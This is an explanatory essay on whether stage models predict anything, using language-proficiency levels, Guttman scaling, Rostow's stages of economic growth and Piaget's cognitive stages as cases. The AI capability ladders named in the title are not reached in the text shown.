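# Have stage models of development ever predicted anything, and what that implies for AI capability ladders

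## What a stage model claims and how to test its predictions

A stage model divides development into ordered levels. Psychologists have drawn up such models for children's thinking, economists for national growth, engineers for the maturity of new technology, and AI companies and researchers for the abilities of AI systems. People use the levels to describe where a case stands now and to predict where it will go next. The description can be useful even when the prediction is wrong, so the two need separate tests.

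Anyone who has taken a language course in Europe has probably come across a stage model. The Council of Europe's *Common European Framework of Reference for Languages*, published in 2001, sorts proficiency in a foreign language into six levels, from beginner to mastery (A1, A2, B1, B2, C1, and C2). A learner at B1 can handle most situations that come up on a trip abroad. A learner at C1 can understand long, demanding texts, including their implicit meaning. Schools use these levels to place students, and many universities require a certain level for entry.

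### Sorting and forecasting

A taxonomy sorts cases into categories, which may be more or less convenient, but nothing that happens later can refute it. A theory of development also lets someone who knows that a case is at level three predict something about it that nobody has observed yet. The same set of levels can serve either purpose, depending on what people claim for it. The Council of Europe, for example, claims little for its six levels of language proficiency. It calls any division into levels partly arbitrary, and a later companion volume compares proficiency to a rainbow, a continuum on which people find it convenient to name six colors.

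People who plan with a stage model usually need more than that. They add four claims, any of which can be false while the others are true.

The *order claim* is that cases pass through the levels in one fixed sequence. A case that reaches a later level while still lacking an earlier one counts against the claim, and if such cases keep appearing, they refute it. The Council of Europe does not make this claim for its language levels. It sees no logical need for a learner to pass through every lower level, since people also progress sideways, from one kind of language use to another. Other schemes keep the claim but loosen it. *The Precaution Adoption Process Model* (Weinstein, Sandman and Blalock, 2008) describes seven stages, from never having heard of a health hazard to routinely guarding against it. The model assumes that people usually go through the stages on the path to action in order,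 but it allows them to slip back or to advance so fast that they effectively skip a stage. These allowances may well be realistic, but each removes an observation that could have refuted the model.

The *coherence claim* is that the abilities assigned to one level arrive together. It is false if people remain at a higher level in one ability than in another. For example, a woman who understands everything her grandparents say in their language but cannot write them a letter might be at C1 in listening and A1 in writing. The language framework allows for this by grading different activities separately. A teacher who tests only listening and infers the student's other levels from it is relying on the coherence claim.

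The *common-quantity claim* is that the levels mark amounts of one underlying quantity, so people can measure progress and extrapolate it to forecast when later levels will arrive. The claim is false if one case is clearly ahead of another on one good measure of that quantity and clearly behind on a second. Repeatedly missed forecast dates are weaker evidence against it, because the pace may have changed.

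Finally, the *consequence claim* is that reaching a level predicts an outcome outside the scheme, so people can base decisions on it. For example, a university that admits foreign students at B2 expects them to be able to follow lectures. If students admitted at B2 fail their courses as often as those admitted at B1, the claim is false for that purpose, even if the language test is accurate. Testing the claim requires collecting students' exam results, because the level descriptions alone can't show whether it is true.

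A model can meet some of these claims trivially. Children reach 1 meter before they reach 1.2 meters, so height bands satisfy the order claim perfectly but explain nothing about growth. In *Stages*, a review of stage measures in health psychology, Sutton borrows the word "pseudostages" for arbitrary slices of a continuous variable. One popular model of quitting smoking separates "action" from "maintenance" at six months after the last cigarette. If the cutoff were moved to four months, some ex-smokers would change stage without having changed themselves.

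### How much arithmetic a level number can bear

A level number looks like a measurement. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. A nominal scale uses numbers only as labels, as on football shirts. An ordinal scale gives only rank, as with the hardness of minerals, so 1, 2, 3 could be relabeled 1, 10, 11. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences in the number are equal differences in the thing measured, so only the zero and the size of the unit can change. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, and "twice as much" is meaningful only on this kind of scale. A statistic suits a scale if the permitted relabelings don't change its meaning.

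Averages fail that test on an ordinal scale. For example, class X has two students at language level A1 and one at B2, while class Y has two at A2 and one at B1. If the four levels from A1 to B2 are numbered 1 to 4, X averages 2.0 and Y averages 2.33, so Y seems to be ahead. But the Council of Europe warns against treating its levels as evenly spaced. It reports that many learners need more than twice as long to get from A2 to B1 as they needed to reach A2, and that the time more than doubles again from B1 to B2. If the time exactly doubles in both cases and A1 is halfway to A2, the four levels take 1, 2, 6 and 14 units of total study time. Using these values instead, X averages 5.33 and Y averages 3.33. The ranking reverses, although no student has changed level. The median student is at A1 in X and A2 in Y under either numbering, which is why Stevens allowed medians on ordinal scales.

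Extrapolation has the same problem, because level numbers don't measure how long each step takes. A student who reaches A2 after one year and assumes she will advance one level a year expects to reach B2 after three. By the Council's rule of thumb, she will need more than seven years.

Researchers disagree about how strict to be about this. Stevens himself did not want to ban averages on ordinal scales, since they often lead to fruitful results, but he warned that they are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using his scale types to guide data analysis at all. Weinstein and colleagues go the other way and would never put stage numbers into a mean, a correlation or a regression, because such calculations assume equal steps along a single dimension, while a stage theory holds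 that people at different stages differ in kind. Anyone who insists that levels differ in kind and then plots them against time has to give up either the claim or the plot. Even without a ban, it seems fair to ask anyone who averages or extrapolates level numbers to show that the steps are roughly equal, or that the conclusion holds under other spacings.

### Guttman's test of order

The order claim can be tested without intervals. The sociologist Louis Guttman developed a test that needs only passes and failures. He used it in research on the morale of American soldiers during the Second World War and explained it in a chapter of Stouffer's *Measurement and Prediction* (1950). Items form a Guttman scale if passing a harder one implies passing every easier one. A case's total score then shows exactly which items it passed. For example, a score of two means it passed the two easiest. Four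 abilities can combine in sixteen ways, but only five fit a perfect scale: 0000, 1000, 1100, 1110 and 1111, where 1 is a pass and the easiest ability comes first.

Real data seldom fit perfectly, so Guttman measured how nearly they do:

reproducibility = 1 − errors / total responses

An error is a response that differs from what the case's place on the scale predicts. Guttman set the threshold for an acceptable scale at 0.90 and said openly that it was arbitrary. The two invented sets below each have five cases and four abilities. The number of errors in a pattern is the fewest changes needed to turn it into a permitted one.

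| Case | Tidy set | Errors | Untidy set | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1111 | 0 | 1111 | 0 |
| B | 1110 | 0 | 0111 | 1 |
| C | 1100 | 0 | 1011 | 1 |
| D | 1011 | 1 | 1100 | 0 |
| E | 1000 | 0 | 0010 | 1 |
| Reproducibility | 1 − 1/20 = 0.95 | | 1 − 3/20 = 0.85 | |
| Guessing the commonest result | 14/20 = 0.70 | | 13/20 = 0.65 | |

Only the tidy set meets the threshold. Changing the order of the abilities does not fix the untidy set. Four of its five cases have the third ability, but putting that ability first still leaves three errors, and no other order leaves fewer.

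The last row matters as much as the one above it because a set of very easy and very hard items will look like a scale whether or not it is one. If 80 percent of people pass an item, guessing "pass" for everyone is right 80 percent of the time, without any use of the ranking. *Example of a Guttman Scale Analysis*, a teaching sheet from California State University, Northridge, therefore divides the gain over guessing by the largest gain possible. The tidy set scores 0.25/0.30, or 0.83, and the untidy set 0.20/0.35, or 0.57. Linacre (2000), in *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data*, reports a customary minimum of about 0.60 for coefficients of this type, though researchers disagree about the formula.

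They also disagree about what counts as an error, so a reported reproducibility figure means little without the counting rule. Linacre explains that some statistical packages treat everyone with the same total alike. Case D in the tidy set has three abilities, so its expected pattern under this method is 1110. Its actual pattern is 1011, which differs in two places and therefore counts as two errors, where the table has one. Reproducibility falls to 0.90 for the tidy set. For the untidy set, with the abilities in the order shown, it falls to 0.70, which is barely better than guessing.

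Five cases are enough to do the arithmetic but too few to support a conclusion, because one changed response moves the result by 0.05. Guttman illustrated the method with 100 people, and for yes-or-no items he recommended using at least ten, including several with nearly even splits. Whatever the sample size, the test measures each case only once. If everyone acquired the abilities in the same order, we would expect a good fit, but observing that order requires following the same cases over time.

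### Orders that hold by definition

The psychologist Brainerd (1978) argued in *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory* that even a perfect score in predicting a sequence is not evidence for stages if the order could not have come out otherwise. Multiplication is repeated addition, so no child can multiply without being able to add. If a child appeared to, researchers would conclude that one of the tests was faulty. Brainerd called this a measurement sequence, in which each later item consists of the one before it plus something more. He thought studying such sequences was a good way to check one's tests, but not a way to show that stages exist. He was criticizing Jean Piaget's account of children's thinking, but the argument applies to any ladder whose upper rungs contain the lower ones.

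Definitions can also make a sequence impossible to follow. In a widely used questionnaire on quitting smoking, as Sutton notes, smokers count as being in the "preparation" stage only if they have tried to quit in the past year, so no one can be in that stage before a first attempt.

Brainerd's broader criticism was that stages often only describe the behavior people think they explain. In his view, a stage model explains behavior only if it describes how the behavior changes with age, identifies the causes of the change, and provides a way to measure those causes separately from the behavior. Without that separate measurement, "the child does this because she is in stage S" amounts to "the child does this." His example is a mother who asks why her baby sucks his thumb and is told that he is in the oral stage. For contrast, he cites a five-stage account of how salamander embryos begin to move,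 in which each stage pairs a movement with events in the nervous system that a biologist can observe independently.

The argument was still going in the same journal four years later, in *Continuing commentary* (1982). Some developmental researchers have since conceded much of it. In *Do Stages Belong at the Center of Developmental Theory?*, Dawson-Tunik, Fischer and Stein treat stages as descriptions and look elsewhere for the principles that explain and predict. But a description can predict without explaining. Sailors got decent forecasts from tide tables long before anyone understood the tides. A description of stages could also predict, provided the regularity is in the cases observed and not just in how the stages are defined.

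### What counts as a successful prediction

A prediction counts in a stage model's favor if somebody made it in advance, it could have failed, and it beat a simple alternative. It must be made in advance because anyone can draw level boundaries to fit a history they already know. Measurement sequences and height bands don't count because they could not have failed. The simple alternative is usually that the existing trend will continue. If a student has improved steadily for three years, we can forecast that she will improve in the fourth without using levels. In Guttman's test, the simple alternative is to guess the most common result.

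People at different stages nearly always differ, but this is weak evidence for a stage model because a smooth process without stages would also produce such differences. Weinstein and colleagues therefore prefer experiments that give people help matched to their own stage or to a different one, and they report a study of this kind from Columbus, Ohio. The city has high levels of radon, a radioactive gas from the soil that causes lung cancer. The researchers selected homeowners who were undecided about testing their homes and others who had decided to test but had not yet done so. They randomly assigned people to receive a video about the local risk, a video on how to test together with an order form, both, or neither. The final sample was 1,897 people.

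If the two groups are at different stages, information about the risk should help undecided people decide but do little for people who have already decided, who mainly need the order form. A theory that applies one equation to everybody does not predict this difference, but the results showed it. The risk video raised the share of undecided people who moved forward at least one stage from 18.8 to 41.7 percent. Among the decided, it raised test orders only from 8.0 to 10.4 percent, a difference that could easily be chance, while the how-to video and order form raised them to 32.5 percent. Showing them the risk video as well brought orders to 35.8 percent, again no clear gain.

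This is about as good as evidence for a stage model gets, but it has weaknesses. Earlier experiments had already found that easier ordering increases testing and that messages about risk alone do not, so only the contrast between the groups was new. Predictions of no effect are also easy to confirm in small samples. Among the undecided, the how-to material raised orders from 5.1 to 10.1 percent in groups of about 135 people, and the researchers counted this as no effect, as their model had predicted. The experiment covered two transitions in a seven-stage model.

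## Steps every case should pass through: Rostow's stages of economic growth

In *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), the American economic historian Walt Rostow placed every society in one of five stages. Rostow, who later advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, presented the scheme as an alternative to Karl Marx's account of history. He attached dates and country names to the stages, so we can check whether countries went through them in the order he gave.

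In a *traditional society*, at least three-quarters of workers produce food, and inventions come too irregularly to keep raising output per head. During the *preconditions for take-off*, farms become more productive, the country builds railways, ports and schools, and it sells enough abroad to pay for machinery. The *take-off* lasts about two decades, during which growth becomes normal. In the *drive to maturity*, modern technology spreads from a few industries to most of the economy. In the *age of high mass consumption*, growth comes mainly from cars, suburban houses and household appliances.

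### How take-off is supposed to work

Rostow gave the take-off three conditions. Net investment rises from about 5 percent of national income or less to over 10 percent. One or more major manufacturing industries grow very fast. The country has, or quickly acquires, political and social institutions that keep the expansion going. A fast-growing industry helps others grow by buying from them, and its owners reinvest their profits. Every such industry eventually slows down, so growth lasts only if new ones keep taking over.

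If it takes $3.50 of new capital to add $1 to annual output, a country that invests 5 percent of its income grows by about 1.4 percent a year, and one that invests 10 percent grows by about 2.9 percent. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, income per head takes about 160 years to double in the first country and just under 40 in the second.

Rostow (1959), in an article also called *The Stages of Economic Growth*, admitted that defining the take-off by its investment rate was "essentially tautological." A country whose output per head keeps growing must be investing enough to outpace its population, so high investment in rich countries is weak evidence for his theory. His testable claim is that investment roughly doubles within about two decades, when growth speeds up.

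These are Rostow's dates for the countries he considered mature:

| Country | Take-off | Maturity | Years from start of take-off to maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1783–1802 | 1850 | 67 |
| France | 1830–1860 | 1910 | 80 |
| United States | 1843–1860 | 1900 | 57 |
| Germany | 1850–1873 | 1910 | 60 |
| Sweden | 1868–1890 | 1930 | 62 |
| Japan | 1878–1900 | 1940 | 62 |
| Russia | 1890–1914 | 1950 | 60 |
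| Canada | 1896–1914 | 1950 | 54 |

Rostow suggested that take-off had begun in India and China in 1952, but added that it was too soon to say whether either would succeed.

### Countries that broke the order

Rostow himself described some exceptions. He said the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand were "born free" of traditional society because their settlers came mostly from a Britain that was already changing. So two of the eight countries in the table skipped the first stage. Canada also had one of the world's highest rates of car ownership in the 1920s, decades before Rostow considered it mature. Britain reached maturity in 1850 but did not begin to move into mass consumption until the 1930s. One obvious explanation, which Rostow acknowledged, is that cars and household appliances did not exist in 1850. If that's right, the fifth stage describes what people bought in the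 twentieth century more than a level that economies reach.

The order of the middle stages is harder to dispute, partly because it follows from Rostow's definitions. A country can't apply modern technology to most of its economy before applying it to a few industries. Brainerd called this kind of order a measurement sequence, and we learn little about growth by observing it.

The preconditions are easier to test. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962) that latecomers had found substitutes for many supposed prerequisites. British manufacturers could finance their early factories largely from private wealth and profits. When Germany industrialized, it had less private capital and a competitive plant cost more, so large banks provided long-term finance. Russia lacked both the private wealth and the banks. Its government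 raised money by taxing the peasants and borrowing abroad, and its railway orders gave factories the customers that a prosperous countryside would have provided. Russian industry grew rapidly in the 1890s while most peasants were still poor and tied to village communes, although Rostow considered a technological revolution in agriculture necessary.

Rostow's scheme allowed for some of this. He gave governments a large role, and he thought that nationalists who felt humiliated by stronger countries had done as much as profit-seeking merchants to modernize Germany, Japan and Russia. In *The Stages of Economic Growth* he also said that "history offers mixed as well as pure cases." But if banks or a finance ministry can replace a missing precondition, a country that lacks the precondition may still be about to take off, and the checklist is much less useful for forecasting.

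Unlike Rostow, who expected latecomers to repeat a sequence, Gerschenkron expected them to differ from the pioneers in predictable ways. He argued that the further behind a country was when it began to industrialize, the faster its industry would grow, the larger its factories would be, and the more it would rely on banks or the state. Fishlow (2003), in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, says that few sophisticated courses in political economy leave this idea out.

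Many later developers are also departing from Rostow's sequence by becoming service economies without first industrializing nearly as much as Europe did. In *Premature Deindustrialization* (2016), the economist Dani Rodrik compared manufacturing's share of employment and output across 42 countries since the mid-twentieth century. In Britain, Sweden and Italy, manufacturing's share of jobs started to fall when income per head was about $14,000 in 1990 dollars. In India and many African countries, it seems to have peaked at about $700. Asian countries that exported manufactured goods largely avoided this early decline, while Latin America was hit hard. Rostow expected manufacturing to drive the take-off, though he might have replied to these findings that his stages concern the spread of technology and not the number of factory jobs.

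### Looking for the jump in investment

The most damaging paper from a 1960 conference on the take-off in Konstanz, Germany, was *Notes on the Take-Off* (Kuznets, 1963). Simon Kuznets, a leader in the historical study of national income, objected that Rostow had not specified what distinguishes modern growth from earlier kinds. He then compared Rostow's dates with the available national accounts and found neither the predicted doubling of the investment share nor the expected acceleration in growth. Where investment did rise, it generally rose more gradually than Rostow had predicted.

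Britain was the most disputed case. The economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that its investment rate probably rose by no more than 1.5 percentage points between 1783 and 1802, but Rostow's model required a rise of at least five points. Their figures were rough, and later estimates showed a larger increase.

In "Empty Economic Stages?" (1965), the economist Albert Fishlow argued that Rostow had proposed two theories of take-off, one about totals for the whole economy, such as the investment rate, and one about leading industries. National totals may fail to jump, which would count against the first theory, but a historian can always find a leading industry, because in any growing economy some industry is growing faster than the rest.

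Rostow answered these criticisms in a retrospective essay, *Development* (1984). He said he had never meant investment to be an independent cause. In his account, new industries raise incomes and profits, which raise investment, which helps industry grow further. He also had better data by then. He had studied twenty countries, with about two-thirds of the world's population, and had usable investment figures for fifteen. All fifteen showed a substantial surge in investment during take-off, though its size varied. When he compared his dates with Kuznets's dates for the start of modern growth in eight countries, seven were almost identical.

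This reply makes it hard to defend the claim that investment never surged. But Rostow chose the take-off periods himself, knowing how each country's growth had turned out, so finding high investment in them is weaker evidence than a forecast would have been. The agreement with Kuznets shows that two scholars can recognize roughly when modern growth began, but not that anyone could have predicted it from the earlier stages.

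### Knowing a take-off only after it has lasted

Rostow distinguished a take-off from earlier industrial booms by the fact that growth survives shocks and continues, which is why he made the stage about two decades long. An observer five years into a boom therefore can't yet know whether it is a take-off. A historian can tell fifty years later, but by then the growth that the label might have helped forecast has already happened.

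In 1959 Rostow named Argentina among the countries already in take-off and said that the bases for sustained growth had been laid. Argentina's income per head was lower in 1990 than in 1970. We could say that the forecast failed, or that Argentina never took off and Rostow had misread its stage. If the second explanation is always available, no stalled economy can count against the claim that growth continues after take-off.

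Researchers can get around this problem by using hindsight to identify periods of lasting growth and then asking whether information available beforehand would have predicted them. Economists took several decades to do this on a large scale.

### Aid policy built on the stages

Governments acted without waiting for such tests. Rostow belonged to a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that spent much of the 1950s arguing for more American aid to poor countries. Its main statement, *A Proposal: Key to an Effective Foreign Policy*, circulated in draft from 1954 and was published as a book in 1957. In it, the group used three stages (preconditions, take-off and self-sustained growth) to help decide how much aid a country could absorb. Aid would rise during take-off, then fall as countries became able to borrow on ordinary commercial terms. The group wanted an extra $2.5 to $3.5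 billion a year, about two-thirds of it from the United States.

Rostow openly explained why the stages were politically useful. A country with an income of $100 per head could hope to reach self-sustained growth, even though it could hardly hope to reach $3,000 within a generation. Legislators also found it easier to vote for aid if they believed it would eventually end.

President Kennedy adopted the case for expanded aid in 1961, the year Rostow joined the White House staff. So policy already reflected the claim that donors can tell from a country's stage how much aid will help and when it can stop. Critics published the main tests of whether the take-off existed only later, in the Konstanz papers of 1963 and Fishlow's article of 1965.

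Rostow himself, though, thought that political crises had done more than his theory to win votes for aid. He pointed to the hostile crowds that met Vice President Nixon in South America in 1958, Fidel Castro's alliance with Moscow, and the anxiety after the first Soviet satellite. The stages gave politicians a ready plan when those crises came. He considered *A Proposal* quite influential, but added that this "in no way guaranteed its validity."

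### What later tests found

Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik's *Growth Accelerations* (2005) is the most useful test for our purposes. They looked for dates between 1957 and 1992 when a country's growth in income per head rose by at least 2 percentage points and then averaged at least 3.5 percent a year for eight years. To exclude mere recoveries, they also required income to end up above its previous peak. They found 83 cases, which means a typical country had roughly a one-in-four chance of an acceleration in any decade.

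They then tried to predict these episodes. Accelerations tended to coincide with increases in investment and trade and with a cheaper currency. Political change and economic reform also had some predictive value. But the vast majority of accelerations were unrelated to the standard determinants, and most reforms did not produce an acceleration. Even these modest results may be too favorable. *Good Estimation or Good Luck?* (Xu, 2011) repeated the analysis and found the results sensitive to changes in the sample or the measures.

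Rostow's defenders could object that eight good years are not a take-off, since a country can have several such episodes and even a fairly rich country can have one. In *Reliving the 50s*, Easterly (2006) used a definition closer to Rostow's, looking for countries that moved from stagnation to lasting growth. He found few, most plausibly only the Asian success stories, and even these did not show the link with aid and investment that the theory predicts. His regressions also gave little support to the idea that poor countries are generally stuck at zero growth until a large push frees them. Aid may still have helped some countries, and Rostow thought it had gained time for South Korea and Taiwan, but Easterly's results undermine the plan of using aid to trigger take-offs.

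The role of investment is less clear. Hausmann and colleagues found that investment tends to rise during accelerations, but Jones and Olken, in *The Anatomy of Start-Stop Growth*, judged its contribution negligible. Both can be true if investment rises too little to explain much of the faster growth. Jones and Olken found that accelerations were mainly accompanied by large, steady increases in international trade. They also found that even very poor countries regularly have periods of rapid growth, which fits poorly with any scheme in which a country has to finish its preconditions first.

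### Which of Rostow's forecasts came true

Rostow made forecasts that could have failed. The clearest are in *The Stages of Economic Growth and the Problems of Peaceful Co-existence*, a lecture he gave in Moscow in May 1959. He had noticed that countries took about sixty years to get from the start of take-off to maturity. He admitted that he had no good explanation for this interval, but he applied it to India and China and concluded that both would be mature powers by 2000 or 2010. He said they might not be rich, but they would be able to apply the full range of modern technology to their resources, and world power would become "truly global" for the first time.

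The forecast looks impressive for China, which overtook Japan in 2010 to become the world's second-largest economy. But China's growth after 1952 was far from steady. When Rostow spoke, the country was entering a famine that killed tens of millions of people, and its output fell by more than a quarter in 1961. India is harder to score. About half of its workers were still in farming in 2010, which hardly suggests that modern technology had reached most of the economy. But Rostow had called the Soviet Union mature when more than 40 percent of its workers were in farming, so on a generous reading of his definition, India would count as mature too. The sixty-year interval is also imprecise. The gaps in his own table range from 54 to 80 years, which would put maturity for both countries anywhere between 2006 and 2032.

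Without using stages, a forecaster could have done about as well as Rostow on the forecast he got most nearly right. Latecomers can copy existing technology, so they can grow faster than the leaders did. By Rostow's own figures, Japan's income per head in the mid-1880s was about a fifth of Britain's, and Japan still largely caught up. India and China were so populous that even partial catching up would make them major powers. This simpler account gives no date, and it too has a poor record as a general rule. For several decades after 1960, poor countries did not on average grow faster than rich ones.

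The stages should have had the advantage in predicting which countries would grow. Rostow's examples of countries already in take-off were India, China, Mexico, Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela. He placed Iran, Iraq, Egypt and Morocco late in the preconditions stage, with Indonesia, Pakistan and Burma at most a little behind, and he doubted that their take-offs would be delayed by more than a decade. Indonesia did grow rapidly from the late 1960s. Burma stagnated, and in 1987 it joined the United Nations' list of least developed countries. He correctly expected much of Africa south of the Sahara to take longer. He did not mention South Korea or Taiwan, which became two of the fastest-growing economies of the next three decades. That omission isn't decisive, because he was only giving examples and, as a guest in Moscow, may have had diplomatic reasons for leaving them out. Still, the lecture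 would have been a poor guide to which countries would grow rapidly.

The economist Robert Solow, who built the standard mathematical model of growth, had asked at Konstanz for what such a choice would require: the starting conditions for a take-off, the rules of behavior and the size of the effects. Rostow offered some general conditions, such as enough infrastructure, including transport, and entrepreneurs willing to use new techniques. But he conceded that "in one sense, the problem may not be soluble," because growth also depended on politics and society.

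## Abilities that should arrive together: Piaget's stages

Economists have only a few dozen countries, each with its own politics, on which to test Rostow's stages, but psychologists can test a stage model on as many children as they can recruit. They have most thoroughly tested the model that the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget developed from the 1920s onward. Piaget gave children small problems and asked them to explain their answers. He concluded that young children know less than older ones and also reason differently, and he divided this change in reasoning into four stages.

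In the *sensorimotor* stage, from birth to about two, babies know the world through what they sense and do, and they gradually learn that objects still exist when out of sight. In the *preoperational* stage, from about two to seven, children use words and images but tend to judge by whatever stands out most. In the *concrete operational* stage, from about seven to eleven, they can carry out an action in their heads and reverse it, so they can reason logically about things in front of them. In the *formal operational* stage, from about eleven, they can reason about possibilities. For example, someone at this stage who wants to know what makes a pendulum swing faster will change the length of the string, the weight and the push one at a time.

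Piaget explained the movement between stages by three processes. *Assimilation* is fitting new experiences into existing beliefs, as a girl who thinks that taller means more will do with most glasses of juice. Eventually her rule fails, perhaps when she pours the juice from a tall glass back into a wide one and gets the amount she started with. Changing the rule to allow for width is *accommodation*. *Equilibration* is the longer process of resolving such conflicts with a more stable way of thinking. Brainerd's complaint about stages that only describe behavior applies to equilibration too, because psychologists had no way to measure it apart from the better answers it was supposed to produce.

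### What passing one task should tell us

Piaget's best-known tasks test *conservation*, the understanding that a quantity stays the same when only its appearance changes. *Evidence for an inhibitory-control theory of the reasoning brain* describes the standard number task, in which an adult lays out two rows with equal numbers of tokens and the child agrees that they match. The adult then spreads out one row and asks again. Children under six or seven tend to say the longer row has more. Older children say the rows are still equal, often adding that you could push the tokens back together.

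Piaget thought that a child who passes has acquired an organized system of reversible mental operations. If he was right, the child should also be able, or nearly able, to put sticks in order of length, and to work out that stick A is longer than stick C from knowing that A is longer than B and B is longer than C. She should know that a bouquet of six roses and four tulips has more flowers than roses, a problem psychologists call class inclusion. In his early theory of number, Piaget made the more specific claim that children build the concept of number by combining classification with ordering, so they should not understand number long before they understand class inclusion.

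### Sequences that hold within a task

Piaget's claim that stages come in a fixed order has a better record than Rostow's. Some of the best evidence comes from people who develop slowly, since a different order should be easiest to spot in them. Weisz and Zigler (1979), in *Cognitive Development in Retarded and Nonretarded Persons*, reviewed 3 longitudinal and 28 cross-sectional studies of people with intellectual disabilities. The great majority of the evidence supported the same sequence as in other children. The one possible exception was people with pronounced abnormalities in the brain's electrical activity.

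Piaget's colleague Bärbel Inhelder carried out one of these studies in the early 1940s. She interviewed 159 people in Switzerland, aged 7 to 52, about whether the amount, weight and volume of a substance stay the same when its shape changes. According to Piaget's later description, everyone who conserved weight also conserved amount, and everyone who conserved volume also conserved both. The interviews were not fully standardized, but the result is striking in such a mixed group. In 1977, Rogers gave 40 profoundly disabled children a series of tasks from the infant stages and applied Guttman's test. The tasks on searching for hidden objects and those on imitating movements each formed a good scale in the order Piaget had given.

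The sequence also seems to hold in most places where researchers have looked. Fandom's psychology encyclopedia mentions a comparison of Australia, the Netherlands, England, New Zealand, Poland and Uganda in which children acquired conservation at slightly different rates. In 1969 Marion de Lemos reported that some Aboriginal Australian children conserved weight before amount, but Pierre Dasen did not find this reversal when he repeated the work.

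How much credit the theory deserves for this depends on whether the order could have been different. Lawrence Kohlberg, who extended Piaget's approach to moral reasoning, argued that the sequence must rest on "a logical analysis of the concept itself." But an order that logic alone fixes is what Brainerd called a measurement sequence. For example, in some tasks a child judges whether water poured into a new glass is as much as it was before pouring. In others, she judges whether it is as much as the water in a third glass that nobody touched. A child who gets the first wrong has little chance of reasoning her way to the second. Inhelder's result is more informative, because the definition of weight doesn't require people to understand it before volume.

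Piaget's sequences hold up much less well when they run across different kinds of task. Gelman and Baillargeon (1983), in *A Review of Some Piagetian Concepts*, report that most children conserve number by six or seven but don't truly understand class inclusion until nine or ten. Piaget's early account of number, which he later abandoned, required the reverse order. Children can also differ in the order in which they pass the same two tasks. In a longitudinal study by Tomlinson-Keasey and colleagues, 13 children passed class inclusion before they conserved amount, 12 afterward, and 13 at the same time. In 1966, Kofsky found an overall order of difficulty among about eleven classification skills, but only 27 percent of her subjects fitted it.

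### The same logic, years apart

The coherence claim was in trouble even in Piaget's own data. He reported that children do not conserve number before six or seven, mass before eight, or weight before ten, and volume comes later still. The reasoning seems to be the same each time, since nobody has added or removed anything. Piaget called such a delay *horizontal décalage*, from the French for a gap or shift. *Stages in Theory and Experiment. Fuzzy-Structuralism and Piagetian Stages* defines it as a systematic delay between tasks that have the same structure. (In *vertical décalage*, children rebuild at a higher stage something they could already do at a lower one, as when a toddler who can find her way around a room later learns to draw a map of it.)

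Piaget explained the delays by proposing that some materials resist logical treatment more than others. This may be true, but the theory gave no way to predict whether a new material would delay an ability by two months or two years, so researchers had to test children first and name the delay afterward.

Most of the studies in Gelman and Baillargeon's review also failed to find high correlations across a wider range of abilities, such as classifying, ordering, conserving and taking another person's point of view. Tuddenham found a correlation of only 0.28 between putting objects in order and drawing inferences about their order. Dimitrovsky and Almy tested 408 children on two tasks that sound almost identical. They found that 134 could arrange objects in order, but only 41 could restore the order after someone had mixed the objects up.

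Osherson devised a more demanding test in 1974. He derived a set of theorems from a formal version of Piaget's logic and turned them into two sets of problems, one about lengths and one about classes. If children solve both with the same mental structure, they should struggle with problems of the same logical form in each set. The two sets were about equally hard overall, but the patterns of errors did not match.

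Gelman and Baillargeon fairly point out that Piaget never said all concrete operational abilities appear at once, and that he often described some as preparing the way for others. Low correlations therefore don't refute him. But if a child can conserve number and still fail half of the other tasks for her stage, a psychologist can't use the number task to tell what stage she is in. Many studies had done that, and Gelman and Baillargeon thought the results were difficult or impossible to interpret.

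Experience also affects which abilities come first. In the 1970s Dasen compared children from Inuit and Aboriginal Australian communities, where people traditionally lived by hunting, with children from a farming community in Ivory Coast. The children from hunting communities were ahead on spatial tasks, and the farmers' children were ahead on conservation of quantity, so neither group was at a higher stage overall. Adults are uneven as well. One of Piaget's spatial tasks asks people to draw the surface of the water in a tilted glass. As *Sex Differences in Piaget's Water Level Tasks* explains, his theory puts mastery at about age nine, yet many university students draw the surface at a slant.

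### When a new procedure changes the child's stage

All of this assumes that we can tell whether a child has an ability. In 1974 the psychologists James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson suggested that children might misunderstand what the adult wants. When an adult deliberately moves the tokens and then repeats the question, a child could naturally think the adult wants a different answer. So the psychologists had a naughty teddy bear mess up one of the rows, apparently by accident.

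JoVE, a journal of filmed experiments, gives a step-by-step version in which the adult acts surprised and cries out that the bear is going to spoil the game. It reports that 12 percent of children answered correctly when the adult moved the tokens on purpose, compared with 62 percent when the bear moved them. The choice of procedure would therefore have changed the stage assigned to about half of the children. But the bear may distract children from what has happened to the tokens. Moore and Frye found in 1986 that when the bear really did add or remove a token, children did worse than in the standard procedure.

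A less dramatic change is to ask the question only once, after the tokens have moved. Rose and Blank found in 1974 that this helped six-year-olds. Samuel and Bryant found the same effect ten years later with 252 children, according to a summary for students by ShortCutsTV (2011). The gain was modest. Five-year-olds averaged 8.5 errors in twelve trials with two questions and 7.3 with one, while eight-year-olds averaged fewer than two either way. *Embodied Action Improves Cognition in Children* reports that children also do better when they carry out the transformation themselves.

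Rochel Gelman found stronger evidence of early number understanding by using fewer objects. In her "magic" experiments, children of three and four learned that a plate with three toy mice was the winner and a plate with two was the loser. She then secretly altered the winning plate. The children still called it the winner if she had only moved the mice closer together, but if she had removed one, they were surprised and often looked for it. Gelman (1978), in *Cognitive Development*, argued from such evidence that psychologists had underestimated preschoolers. Defenders of Piaget replied that the magic task is easier because it hides the misleading change from the child, whereas conservation requires the child to deal with it. This objection is reasonable, because a child who knows that moving three mice doesn't alter their number may still be unable to resist the impression that a long row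 has more.

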